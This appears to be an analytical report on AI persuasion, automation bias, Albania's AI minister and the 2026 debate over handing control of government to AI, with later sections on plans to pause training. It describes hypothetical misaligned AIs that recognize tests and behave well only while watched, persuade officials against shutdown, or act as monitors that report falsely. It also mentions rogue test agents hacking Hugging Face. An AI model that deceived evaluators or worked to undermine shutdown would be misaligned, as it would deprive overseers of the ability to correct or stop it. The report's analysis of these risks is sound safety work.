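The 12.9-point shift measures how far people's views moved, not how many people changed sides. Someone who moves from 20 to 33, for example, is still opposed. Among people who began by opposing the position, 48 percent of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked with a person.

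In the last experiment, the AI also got people to give more money to charity. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, while the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

Most of the persuasive effect wore off. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months after their conversation. Among the 2,782 who answered the political questions, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

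An earlier experiment found no advantage for AI. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to campaign videos lasting 30 to 60 seconds, using 5,267 people and three policy issues. The videos were, if anything, slightly more persuasive. The results can both be right, because the debaters had to type their arguments in a chat window, the format that suits AI best, while campaign videos are polished and have pictures and sound. Neither experiment tested face-to-face persuasion, which accounts for much of the persuasion aimed at ministers.

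None of the participants had to make an official decision, and the AI wasn't pleading for its own survival. Still, two of the 2026 results bear on officials. People could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Knowledge of the issue helped only a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among less informed people and 5.4 points among better informed people.

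The fading of the effect does little to help an official who has to decide whether to shut down a system while talking to it. Waiting should help, but the researchers didn't test how much of the effect remained after a day or a week, and an official who consults an AI every morning would never be away from it for ten months. The researchers did find one simple precaution, which was to limit the AI to messages of human length, written at human speed. Under those limits, it did no better than the coached debaters.

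### Officers, officials and automated advice

An official can also yield to an AI that makes no effort to persuade. Researchers use the term automation bias for relying too heavily on a machine, for example by following it when it is wrong. They distinguish it from algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's correct advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, but says the strength of the bias seems to depend on the task, the system's design and whether people have to answer for the result.

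*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment with 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point. The cadets had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries, who had taken the same test in 2022.

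On the easier aircraft, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 percent of trials and the public did so in 9.0 percent. Both groups rejected correct advice far more often, in about 45 percent of trials. The 3.9 and 9.0 percent figures understate how often participants followed wrong advice, because they are shares of all the trials analysed, including those where the AI was right. The researchers estimate that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

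Ignoring a machine can also be deadly. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew had rejected their computer's correct identification of the plane as civilian.

Israeli military personnel also tended to distrust an AI's recommendations in two experiments reported in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. The 2,015 participants used a replica of a real AI targeting system. They distrusted it more when a strike was likely to harm many civilians, and less when it explained its recommendations.

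This seems to conflict with reports from Gaza. In a comment on the security expert Bruce Schneier's post *AI for Military Support* (2026), a reader quoted the same paper's passage about Lavender, an Israeli system that identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the war. Operators reportedly approved some of its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. The reader wondered whether soldiers had been more careful because they knew researchers were watching. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports were probably wrong to blame hasty operators, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence level commanders had decided to accept.

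If that is right, the important decision came before any operator saw a target. Reviewing 37,000 targets would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, and more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each. A commander who sets the pace largely decides how much checking the staff can do, however sceptical they are.

Staffing can have the same effect. An American army corps using the Maven Smart System, which helps find targets, needed only 20 people to match a unit that had used more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. An officer who came to distrust such a system might have nobody else to ask. Carnegie Endowment (2026) treats the speed and scale of AI-assisted targeting as a separate problem from how people respond to the AI's advice.

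There is less evidence about senior officers and civilian officials. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. They trusted AI more when it was precise, stayed partly under human control, served non-lethal purposes and was subject to international oversight. But they were rating hypothetical systems, and people don't always behave as they say they would. Snow interviewed front-line officials who used algorithmic tools and found that most combined the tool's advice with their own judgement. Ignoring the advice was the next most common response, and simple deference was rare.

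So the fear that people in uniform or in public offices will obey whatever a computer tells them has little support in these studies. But there are three reasons to expect a misaligned AI to do better than the advisers in the experiments:

- Its record would probably be better. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with systems that were consistently accurate than with erratic ones. An AI that had given excellent advice for years would meet much less resistance the first time it gave bad advice.
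- It might control the evidence about itself. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been through extensive testing. That is good practice, but only if the test results are honest.
- It might just keep quiet. The cadets always received advice before they could revise an answer, so the experiment couldn't measure how often people fail to act because a machine raises no alarm. An official who sides with an AI through passivity would make exactly this mistake.

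### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI program called Diella to his new government. Semafor's *Albania appoints first AI minister to oversee public procurement* (2025) reported that Diella would award all public tenders, the contracts under which the state hires private companies. Bribery and threats had long been a problem in tendering, and Rama promised that tenders would be "100% incorruptible".

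Diella's formal position was much weaker than its title suggested. It wasn't in the 16-member cabinet that President Bajram Begaj approved on September 15. According to DW, the decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister", which did not legally exist. On September 18, its avatar, a woman in traditional dress, told parliament that it was "not here to replace people, but to help them" (Fortune, 2025).

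Diella's work was also more limited than the announcement suggested. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault explains that Diella would help draft the government's requirements, set out who could bid, propose price limits and check that bidders' documents were complete and valid. A human procurement expert would review its recommendations at each stage before they became official, and the system would record how it reached them. bne IntelliNews reported in *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* that Rama wanted to transfer decisions to Diella gradually and had mused about a future AI prime minister.

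Despite its grand title, Diella had no final authority under these arrangements, and Rama remained answerable for what it did. Similarly, the Emirates' plan was for an AI cabinet member without a vote.

The human review could still become less rigorous over time. An expert who overrules a system that the prime minister has called incorruptible may have to explain why, and may even look corrupt, while approving its choice requires no explanation. A bribe to an official usually buys one contract, but a minister, programmer or hacker who could secretly alter Diella might influence all of them. The more immediate danger is therefore that people would misuse the AI, but a misaligned system in the same position would receive just as little scrutiny.

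### Polls on rule by AI

Some voters say they would go further than Rama has. In November 2025, Rasmussen Reports polled 1,496 likely American voters aged 18 to 39 for the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank. The pollster first told respondents that many Americans are unhappy with their politicians and officials, then asked whether, if AI continued to improve, they would support a proposal to "take power away from most human lawmakers" and let an advanced AI control most public policy decisions (Rasmussen Reports, 2025).

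Rasmussen Reports found 41 percent in favour, 49 percent against and 10 percent unsure. Opponents also felt more strongly, as 35 percent of respondents strongly opposed the idea and 21 percent strongly supported it. The margin of error was 3 points for each figure and nearly 5 for the 8-point gap between them, so opponents probably did outnumber supporters. The Christian Post reports that 36 percent would also let an AI control individual and family rights, including rights to speech and religious practice.

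The wording probably raised support, because it reminded people that politicians are unpopular just before offering to replace them, and "if AI continues to improve" let each person imagine an AI they would trust. The poll also left out everyone over 39. Its results may reflect young voters' frustration with Congress more than a desire to be governed by AI.

The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) reported an earlier survey in which a quarter of Europeans preferred AI to politicians for making policy decisions. The two polls used different questions in different countries, so the higher American figure doesn't show that support has grown.

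Supporting rule by a hypothetical AI is also different from siding with a misaligned one. A voter could want a trustworthy AI to run the country and still expect the government to switch off a dangerous one. But an elected official who wanted to protect a popular AI might not have to do it secretly, because some voters would approve.

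## Autumn 2026: the dispute over handing control to AI

In October 2026 the essayist Scott Alexander published "Against Against Handover", a defence of putting aligned AIs in charge. Critics responded within weeks, and the dispute reached the news in late November, when Axios reported that some people at Anthropic held similar views to Alexander's. None of the people involved wanted to help a misaligned AI, but anyone who wrongly believed that an AI was aligned could openly and lawfully give it far more power than a traitor could.

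### Alexander's argument and the five versions of handover

Alexander defends handing control to AI as a way of serving human interests. In one argument, he treats the state as a provider of services people need, such as keeping the peace, settling disputes and paying pensions. If machines could do this work better than officials, he argues, people may automate it, as they have automated other services.

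The comparison is persuasive for public services, but it supports delegation to AI better than it supports a handover of control. Few people would insist on a slower or more corrupt pensions office just because humans ran it, and Albania's experiment with public tenders began from similar reasoning. However, a state also decides which services people get, who pays for them and who may use force. A customer who automates a service normally keeps the right to cancel it, and a handover gives up that right.

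Under a handover, citizens would lose their collective power to dismiss a bad government. They would lose it even though one voter among 150 million has almost no influence on who governs, which is why a defender could reply that ordinary citizens have little to lose.

Alexander describes five versions of handover, which Parekh places in order on a slider that starts at "Today: humans". The names of the first four draw on familiar political ideas, which give a rough sense of what each might leave to people:

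1. "Kemalist AI" recalls Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. The Turkish army long considered itself the guardian of his secular republic, and several times it removed elected governments and later returned power to civilians. An AI in that role would presumably leave everyday politics to people and step in when they threatened the constitution.
2. "President Claude" suggests an AI in an office that a person now holds. Presidents usually have to deal with a legislature, courts and elections, and people might keep all of these.
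3. "Parliament of Angels" suggests a group of benevolent AIs that debate and make the laws. People could still live under rules that somebody had argued over, but they wouldn't be the ones arguing.
4. "Night Watchman" is the philosophers' name for a state that protects people from violence, theft and fraud and does nothing else. People would have great freedom in how they lived, but the AI would have the last word on force.
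5. "God" is a single AI that decides the direction of the world.

Putting the night watchman after the president makes sense, even though the watchman has much less to do, if the versions differ mainly in how hard it would be for people to take their power back. Voters can remove a president who governs badly, but they would have no way to dismiss a watchman that controls all the force there is.

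Teslo thinks, with some hesitation, that Alexander favours the fifth version. He asks why people who had built a godlike AI, and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, shouldn't just tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". That instruction would end humanity's part in governing itself.

His condition also doesn't specify who has to be satisfied. It could be most of the world's adults, a government, or a few dozen researchers at the company that built the AI. In the last case, the rest of humanity would learn of the decision afterwards.

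### Consent and democracy

Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer, had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she published her essay on November 11. She accepts that people might live in great comfort after a handover, but objects that they would no longer decide the direction of their civilization. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would consent to it.

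A referendum would only partly solve the problem. Voters could agree to begin a handover, but if it was permanent, their children could never withdraw from it, whereas democracies usually let each generation amend what the last one decided. An AI that stood to gain power could also take part in the campaign, and in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI changed people's views more than champion debaters did. A narrow vote for handover would therefore be poor evidence of what people wanted before the AI tried to persuade them.

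Teslo also worries about how people would remain useful to one another. The insiders she meets take the permanent loss of human work almost for granted, and she has heard hardly any satisfying answer to this question. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, describes a smaller version of this loss that has already happened. A friend asked Claude to improve the fastest computer-assisted run through *Pokémon Blue*, a game the friend had never run, and had a new world record after a couple of days of prompting. The record is real and harmless, but it is hard to say what the friend achieved.

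This objection applies even to a perfectly aligned AI. If people care about governing themselves as well as about being governed well, an AI that ruled them would deprive them of something they value, even if it served them in everything else. Alexander's defenders can fairly answer that an aligned AI would know this and leave people plenty to decide, but people would then have that freedom only because the AI allowed it.

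### How many people favour handover

Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community outside the big companies holds some version of the handover view, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside them. Her estimate isn't based on a survey, so it has the same weaknesses as Andrew Critch's figures for successionism. She was new to the city, and the people she had met there weren't a random sample.

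The figure's meaning has also changed as others have repeated it. Parekh uses it for the share who hold "some version" of the view, in a passage that covers both people who would welcome a benevolent superintelligence and people resigned to one. Williams writes that the same 30 to 40 percent "supports" handover. If 35 people in a hundred held some version of the view, but two-thirds of them merely expected a handover and disliked the idea, only about 12 would be supporters. In October, Williams had already described handover as mainstream among effective altruists, but that is another observer's impression.

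Other evidence comes from what prominent people have said. Parekh cites a 2025 interview in which Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, said he expected a "handoff". Teslo's essay links to a survey of AI company founders' statements about a good future, which tracks who mentions Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels. In these books, benevolent AIs called Minds run a civilization without scarcity, and people live happily in their care. Dario Amodei once named the Culture as the closest picture of a good future, and Elon Musk has called the novels the best picture of a future with AI. Admiring the novels shows what some of these people find attractive, but it doesn't commit them to a plan.

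### Ball's "silent consensus"

In a lecture at Harvard on October 22, Dean Ball said he despised what he called the AI industry's "silent consensus" that machines would replace people as the driving force in society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people shared this view because they thought the outcome was inevitable, and that they didn't think it was good.

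Ball worked on the AI Action Plan as a White House adviser and is now head of strategic futures at OpenAI. His career shows that someone can work for an accelerationist administration, then for a company racing to build superintelligence, and still strongly oppose handing power to AI. His current employer also has a commercial interest in the argument. Ball (2026) notes in *The Silent Consensus*, published on OpenAI's website on November 18, that the views are his own.

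If Ball is right about the insiders, the main danger is that people will accept handover because they think it's inevitable. Richard Sutton's claim that succession is inevitable carries the same danger. Even a regulator who thinks handover is wrong may see no point in opposing it if they expect it to happen anyway. The employee who told Teslo that he saw no other outcome may be more typical than anyone who welcomes handover.

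Ball argues against inevitability by pointing out that change has been slower than believers expected. If someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, he said, they would probably have predicted much higher unemployment than there is. This is a reasonable point about forecasts, but it's less reassuring about the future, because companies often take years to reorganize around a new technology and the most capable systems are only months old. Ball admits he could be wrong. If companies run by AI began to outcompete those run by people, he said, many basic principles of liberalism "may well have to go out the window".

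He says less about what should happen instead. According to The Harvard Crimson, he thinks the industry lacks a positive vision of future institutions, and he hopes people will use AI to become "a man expanded" rather than something transhuman. He also expects governments to make much of their AI policy during crises. The newspaper mentions two recent ones. A hacker had used AI agents that month to break into more than a hundred company websites, and in July hundreds of OpenAI's own rogue test agents had hacked parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

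Crises like this could lead people to hand control to AI even if they never meant to support doing so. If attacks arrive faster than staff can read the alerts, an agency may let an AI run its defences, and its director may later find that nobody remembers how to run them without it. The director would have made a sensible decision under pressure and might never get a good chance to reverse it.

### Whether the opponents have an alternative

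Zvi Mowshowitz opposes handover too, but he thinks most of his allies have avoided the hard question of what to do instead. He argues that every proposed alternative is either worse or too unstable to last, and the only exception he knows of is not building superintelligence. He thinks most AI companies know that handover is deeply unwanted, have nothing better to propose, and speak vaguely about democracy in the hope that somebody will find a solution later.

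The instability comes largely from competition. Of two companies with equally good AI, one might require a manager to approve every important decision, while the other lets the AI decide and tell the managers afterwards. If the AI's judgement is better than the managers', the second company will be faster and make fewer mistakes, and the first will have to copy it or lose its customers. Armies and governments would face the same pressure. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon", quoted by Mowshowitz, says it is easy to oppose handoff in principle, but that organizations converge on giving more and more of themselves to the machines, whatever their original purpose.

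Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has worked on alignment at OpenAI, has proposed one of the more detailed alternatives. He wants people to remain in control with the help of AI monitors. Aligned AIs would stay ahead of misaligned ones and use that lead to keep them too weak to endanger the world. Barak concedes that the present path doesn't lead to this outcome. According to Mowshowitz, the plan also needs a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or implement one.

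On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* likewise proposed limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. Mowshowitz thought the post excellent, but objected in his weekly newsletter that saying "handover is not the plan" isn't a plan. He concluded that if nobody has a good plan even for an aligned superintelligence, it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build one.

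His reasoning is sound if superintelligence makes human authority merely formal and if rivals can't agree on anything, but the second assumption is more doubtful. Governments have spent decades maintaining some agreements that would otherwise have fallen apart, including the treaty that protects the ozone layer. An agreement to keep people in charge would be harder to enforce than that treaty, because inspectors can measure a banned chemical in the air, while a company could easily pretend that its managers still made the decisions. A limit on building superintelligence would probably be easier to check than a promise about how to use it.

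Handover could also happen in stages, beginning inside AI companies. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* separates a company's internal decisions, such as research, safety and when to release a model, from external ones, such as public relations and dealings with government. If a company handed over its internal decisions, an AI would help decide whether its own successor was safe. If it handed over the external ones, an AI would manage relations with the officials who regulate it, and those officials might not know whether they were hearing the AI's judgement or a person's. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, has called on governments to get much better information about this, including company reports on how much of the relevant work AI now does.

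*three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that a handover might slow things down, although people usually expect it to speed everything up. The most likely reason for a handover would be fear that a rogue superintelligence or a rival company was about to get ahead, and people in a hurry would want their AI to hurry too. If a handover did slow things down, it could reduce the pressure for the next one, but a company that handed over alone would still have rivals.

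### The Axios report and the denials

On November 25, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for Axios, that executives at other companies were pushing back against a view common inside Anthropic. According to people familiar with internal discussions, some employees agreed that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems rather than fight to keep control. As Mills describes the reasoning, once an AI could clearly prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it would be irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this with self-driving cars, which they say people should use once statistics show they are safer.

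The comparison has the same weakness as the argument about the state. If a type of car starts killing pedestrians, a city can count the deaths and ban the car while most of the population is still alive, but a failed handover to AI might produce no usable statistics.

Mills also collected remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive:

| When | Subject | What Amodei said |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | The economy | In one possible future, AIs might share out resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps on the basis of human values |
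| November 2024 | Research | AIs could lead scientific projects and give orders to humans or other AIs |
| February 2026 | Safety | In "life-critical" cases, people will really want to turn decisions over to AI |
| February 2026 | Defence | Democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries use them first |

He has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Most of these remarks are about delegating particular kinds of work. His remark about the economy comes closest to describing a handover of control, because whoever distributes an economy's resources has power over nearly everything else, but he offered it as one possibility. The remark about weapons may matter more in practice, because soldiers can refuse orders, and an army that doesn't need them loses that check, whoever gives the orders.

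The most damaging item was a slide, made public in a lawsuit, that described Anthropic's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz traced it to a 2023 presentation, doubted that it had gone through full corporate approval, and noted that it wasn't Amodei speaking. The slide is reasonable evidence that somebody at the company thought in these terms at the time.

Amodei replied the same day. In a statement reproduced in Lovely's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026), he called it absurd to suggest that he wants people to "surrender human free will", and said that his essays constantly return to the need for legitimate democratic processes to govern AI. Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance* reports that he called AI-led governance a "terrible idea". Castro reported in Newsweek that Amodei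 distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task such as driving a car, and that Axios stood by its story. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, also disavowed the consensus that Ball describes.

Connor Williams didn't believe Amodei's denial. He argues that Amodei's writing reasonably suggests support for handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Mowshowitz looked into the same question and concluded that, as far as he knew, the denial matched Amodei's other public statements.

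Part of this disagreement is about words. Amodei denied wanting AI to govern, which is close to denying that he supports handover. He didn't deny that AI would make a very large number of important decisions, so anyone who thinks those decisions will amount to governing may reasonably feel that his denial resolves little of the dispute. His colleagues' remarks are evidence about the company but don't show what he thinks. Mills's sources described "some employees", who may well disagree with their chief executive.

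The journalist Garrison Lovely made a different objection, which doesn't depend on Amodei's sincerity. Lovely argues that trying to replace people with machines is incompatible with a truly democratic approach, because nobody voted for the project and nobody would given the chance. Lovely objects to building the AI at all without public consent, which comes before Teslo's question of when the public would consent to a handover. The objection applies equally to OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

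### Commercial rivals and politicians

Some of Anthropic's critics were also its competitors. Mowshowitz thought "top AI executives" in the Axios story was largely code for a line that often comes from OpenAI, and he quoted an observer who considered some of Sam Altman's recent comments thinly veiled criticism of Amodei. In early November, Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'* had reported Altman's warning against surrendering decisions to advanced systems. Ball, who works for OpenAI, told Mills that the silent consensus was "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", and that some people there did think it was good. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that society should not accept a handover. He was reflecting on a mathematical breakthrough by Anthropic, which had just gone public.

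Few accusations would have better served a rival who wanted to hurt Anthropic that month. It may still be true, and Ball's contempt for the silent consensus sounds sincere. But the accusation is little evidence of how the companies would behave. All of them are building systems meant to outperform people, and the OpenAI employee who described organizations giving more of themselves to the machines wasn't singling out Anthropic.

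The companies also share a reason to deny wanting a handover, or to keep quiet if they expect one. According to Mills, some AI leaders are privately frustrated by talk of turning over decisions because they fear it is feeding a public and political backlash. Officials can therefore learn more from claims they can check. For example, Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, and outsiders could test whether the training works.

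Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible Democratic candidate for president in 2028, joined the backlash with a religious argument. In an interview with Axios that week, he cited the Book of Genesis and said that God gave humanity dominion over the Earth, "not to robots, not to agents". If the right to rule belongs to people, as he argues, then even a competent and aligned AI has no claim to it. Evidence about how well AI performs is therefore unlikely to change his position, which may be an advantage if a very persuasive AI ever tries to convince him.

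A politician's opposition to handing control to AI doesn't tell us what he would do about a particular system. A governor could reject machine rule on religious grounds and still renew the contract for the software that runs the state's hospitals. Politicians who oppose handover may also find less public support than they expect. Williams calls handover extremely unpopular with the public, but many of the young voters in the Rasmussen poll supported something close to it, though the pollster didn't mention a permanent loss of control.

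### The good-faith error

Alexander, Teslo and Ball disagree about what to do with an aligned AI. A misaligned AI that seemed aligned would be a problem for all three.

A supporter of handover would give AI power with good intentions. He wouldn't be a successionist or expect any reward, and he might have spent his career trying to make AI safe. If he led a government, he could pass laws that protected the AI from sabotage, put its critics under investigation and order the armed forces to accept its instructions. He could defend each step as protecting something that served everyone. Officials who tried to stop him would appear to be defending their own jobs against something better.

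Opponents of handover can make the same mistake while keeping people formally in charge. *Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes trusting an AI, meaning it could ruin you if it chose to, from letting it make decisions, and people can do either without the other. Under Barak's plan, people would make the decisions but trust AI monitors to report honestly on other AIs. If the monitors were misaligned, those decisions would be based on false reports. Ball's "man expanded" would also have to trust the AI that expanded him.

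The two cases still differ, because a person who discovers the deception can switch off the system if they have kept the authority to do so, but not after a full handover.

### What evidence could justify the step

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should hand over control only once the AIs are "aligned, coherent, and well-tested". Testing has to establish that they are aligned, but the proposal also requires AIs whose values change as they reflect. Testers would therefore have to judge how an AI revises its values as well as which values it holds now.

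Even if an AI's values stay fixed, behavioural tests provide limited evidence that it is aligned. Suppose that before testing, an AI is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. Aligned AIs pass every test. Most misaligned AIs eventually fail, but 20 percent of them can recognize a test and behave well until it is over. Out of 200 such AIs, the 100 aligned ones and 20 of the misaligned ones pass every test, so an AI that passes has a 100 in 120, or 83 percent, chance of being aligned. Another thousand tests of the same kind wouldn't raise that figure, because the 20 deceptive AIs would pass those too.

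How much confidence is enough depends on what people would gain by giving up their veto. They could let an AI do nearly all the work of government and still keep the right to overrule it. Handing over final power adds only the benefit of no longer overruling the AI when it is right. Call that gain *g*, and call the loss from handing final power to a misaligned AI *L*. If a veto would have prevented the loss, handover is worthwhile only when the probability *q* that the AI is aligned satisfies

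*qg* > (1 − *q*)*L*, which is the same as *q* > *L* / (*L* + *g*)

If *L* is 100, the required confidence is as follows:

| Gain from giving up the veto | Confidence needed that the AI is aligned |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 99.0% |
| 5 | 95.2% |
| 30 | 76.9% |

The 83 percent from the tests would be too low for the first two rows but enough for the third. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how badly people would use the veto. Someone who expects elected governments to cope, as they usually have, will put the gain near the top of the table. Someone who expects a dictator to take control of obedient AI, a danger Tom Davidson has written about, may put it near the bottom and trust an AI on much weaker evidence. The calculation also assumes that the veto would work. If a misaligned AI could deceive people into never using it, keeping the veto would protect them less and the required confidence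 would fall.

Better evidence would have to come from something other than how the AI behaves when observed. Researchers can measure how often inspectors miss hidden goals by training a model to have one and asking a separate team, which doesn't know the goal, to find it. About 3,000 trials without a failure would give 95 percent confidence that inspectors miss fewer than one in a thousand. In the example above, a miss rate of one in a thousand would raise the 83 percent to 99.9. But even 3,000 successes would not be conclusive, because a planted goal may be easier to find than one that developed by accident, and the models used for practice may be less clever than the one being assessed.

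Who judges the evidence also matters. If four companies each have a misaligned AI, and each company independently has a 10 percent chance of being fooled, the chance that at least one hands over control by mistake is 34 percent. Careful companies can't prevent this on their own, because the first company to be satisfied decides for everyone. Teslo's demand for consent would help, since a public decision would give outsiders time to look for errors before any company handed over control.

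A government could also extend an AI's powers for short periods, which would show whether the AI was competent and catch some bad systems. But no trial, however long, would show that a permanent handover was as safe as a renewable one, because an AI that wanted power for itself would behave well for as long as people could take its powers away. The case for a permanent handover depends on distrusting people more than machines, or on having no time left.

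### Buterin's objection to racing carefully

Time also runs short in a plan for AI companies that Alexander wants to keep possible. His post "Against SURA" is about employees who believe that their own company is recklessly building technology that could end the world. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", and it means resigning at once and explaining the danger to governments and the media. Alexander opposes it, and wants to preserve room for what he calls "plan C". Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, summarizes that plan roughly as follows:

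1. Companies that take alignment seriously race ahead and widen their lead over those that don't.
2. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, the careful companies agree to pause. There may be only one of them by then.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last possible moment before the less careful companies catch up.

Vitalik Buterin, who proposed d/acc as an alternative to e/acc, has admired Alexander since his teens. He compares plan C to a post by an American technology entrepreneur who is openly domineering about winning the race. Buterin writes that Alexander's version sounds far wiser, but that in practice the two "amount to basically the exact same thing". In his view, both argue that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we must build it first.

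Buterin's objection is moral as well as practical, and he takes it from Alexander's own writing of the 2010s. Alexander argued then that people should prefer methods that work better for those who are right than for those who are wrong. Honest debate qualifies because the side with the truth can usually find better evidence, whereas violence works just as well for people who are wrong. Racing seems closer to violence in this respect, since the lead goes to whoever has the most chips and the best engineers, whatever their intentions. Buterin also asks what would happen if everyone followed the same rule. Every company that considered itself careful would accelerate, and most companies see themselves that way.

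Buterin's comparison is fair for the first stage of the plan, because a regulator watching two companies buy chips and train larger models couldn't tell which of them intended to stop. It is less fair for the later stages, because an open accelerationist has no plan to pause, and a few months of work on the dangerous system itself might be more useful than years of work on weaker ones.

Whether the bargain is good depends on how much the careful company's racing brings forward the arrival of dangerous AI. Suppose dangerous AI would arrive in six years if the company didn't race, but will arrive in three if it does, with the company six months ahead. The company would then have six months to make its system safe, but the world would have three fewer years to prepare. If rivals would have gone almost as fast anyway, and racing brought the date forward by only a month, the lead could easily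 be worth having. Buterin says he has only medium confidence in his argument, and thinks anyone more confident than that about where AI is heading is "totally crazy".

He blames a change in the intellectual life of the San Francisco Bay Area, where he thinks people used to look for principles that a large coalition could share and now rely on a small one. Plan C fits that description, because one company might choose when to release a superintelligence into a world that had never agreed to it. The company would also have to judge the evidence for alignment before its competitors caught up. If the nearest rival was three weeks behind, it would have three weeks to finish the tests, however long they ought to take.

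## Late 2026: plans to let governments halt AI training, and who would hold that power

A company trying to stay ahead of a rival judges its own safety tests under time pressure. By the end of 2026, several people had proposed giving the power to halt training to someone else, such as a federal agency, a group of rival companies or a coalition of governments. The plans differ a good deal in what would happen if whoever held that power favoured acceleration or handover.

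The US government had already used a power of this kind without any new law, when Howard Lutnick's export controls led Anthropic to take its Fable and Mythos models offline in June 2026. The order required the company to stop foreign nationals from using them, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026). Masnick, writing in Techdirt, reports that the trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, traces the affair to a phone call from the chief executive of Amazon, Andy Jassy, whose company is one of Anthropic's biggest investors. The models would have stayed online if Jassy hadn't called or if officials had decided not to act.

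Masnick also noticed that venture capitalists who had accused Joe Biden of wanting to shut down powerful models seemed happy for Trump to do it. Looking at who holds a power to stop AI now is a poor way to judge it, because someone else will hold it later.

In September the administration chose a much softer approach when Trump and six AI companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the day's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Under the accord, the companies' own leaders still decide whether to halt training.

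### The employees' letter

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted the tools built first, and who would control them could be decided later.

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks this vagueness is the main problem with pacing. He compares pacing to flattening the curve of an epidemic, with AI development going faster when institutions can cope and slower when they can't, but says nobody knows what that would mean in practice. The events of June support his expectation that governments will try it soon anyway, perhaps because self-improving AI has frightened them, and will adopt a flawed version if nobody has prepared a better one.

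Having the tools ready would help even if an accelerationist government declined to use them, because its successor wouldn't have to build them from scratch. But equipment that can prove a data centre isn't training a forbidden model may also reveal a lot about its owner's business to whoever runs the checks, a drawback that *Draconian measures* raised about controls on computing.

### Amodei's proposed law

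Dario Amodei had a more definite plan. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed five principles for legislation.

Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, would test the most advanced models for dangers that include biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block its release, its use inside the company or the training run. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei as wanting a defined administrative process for this, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Anthropic had faced something like such a judgement call in June.

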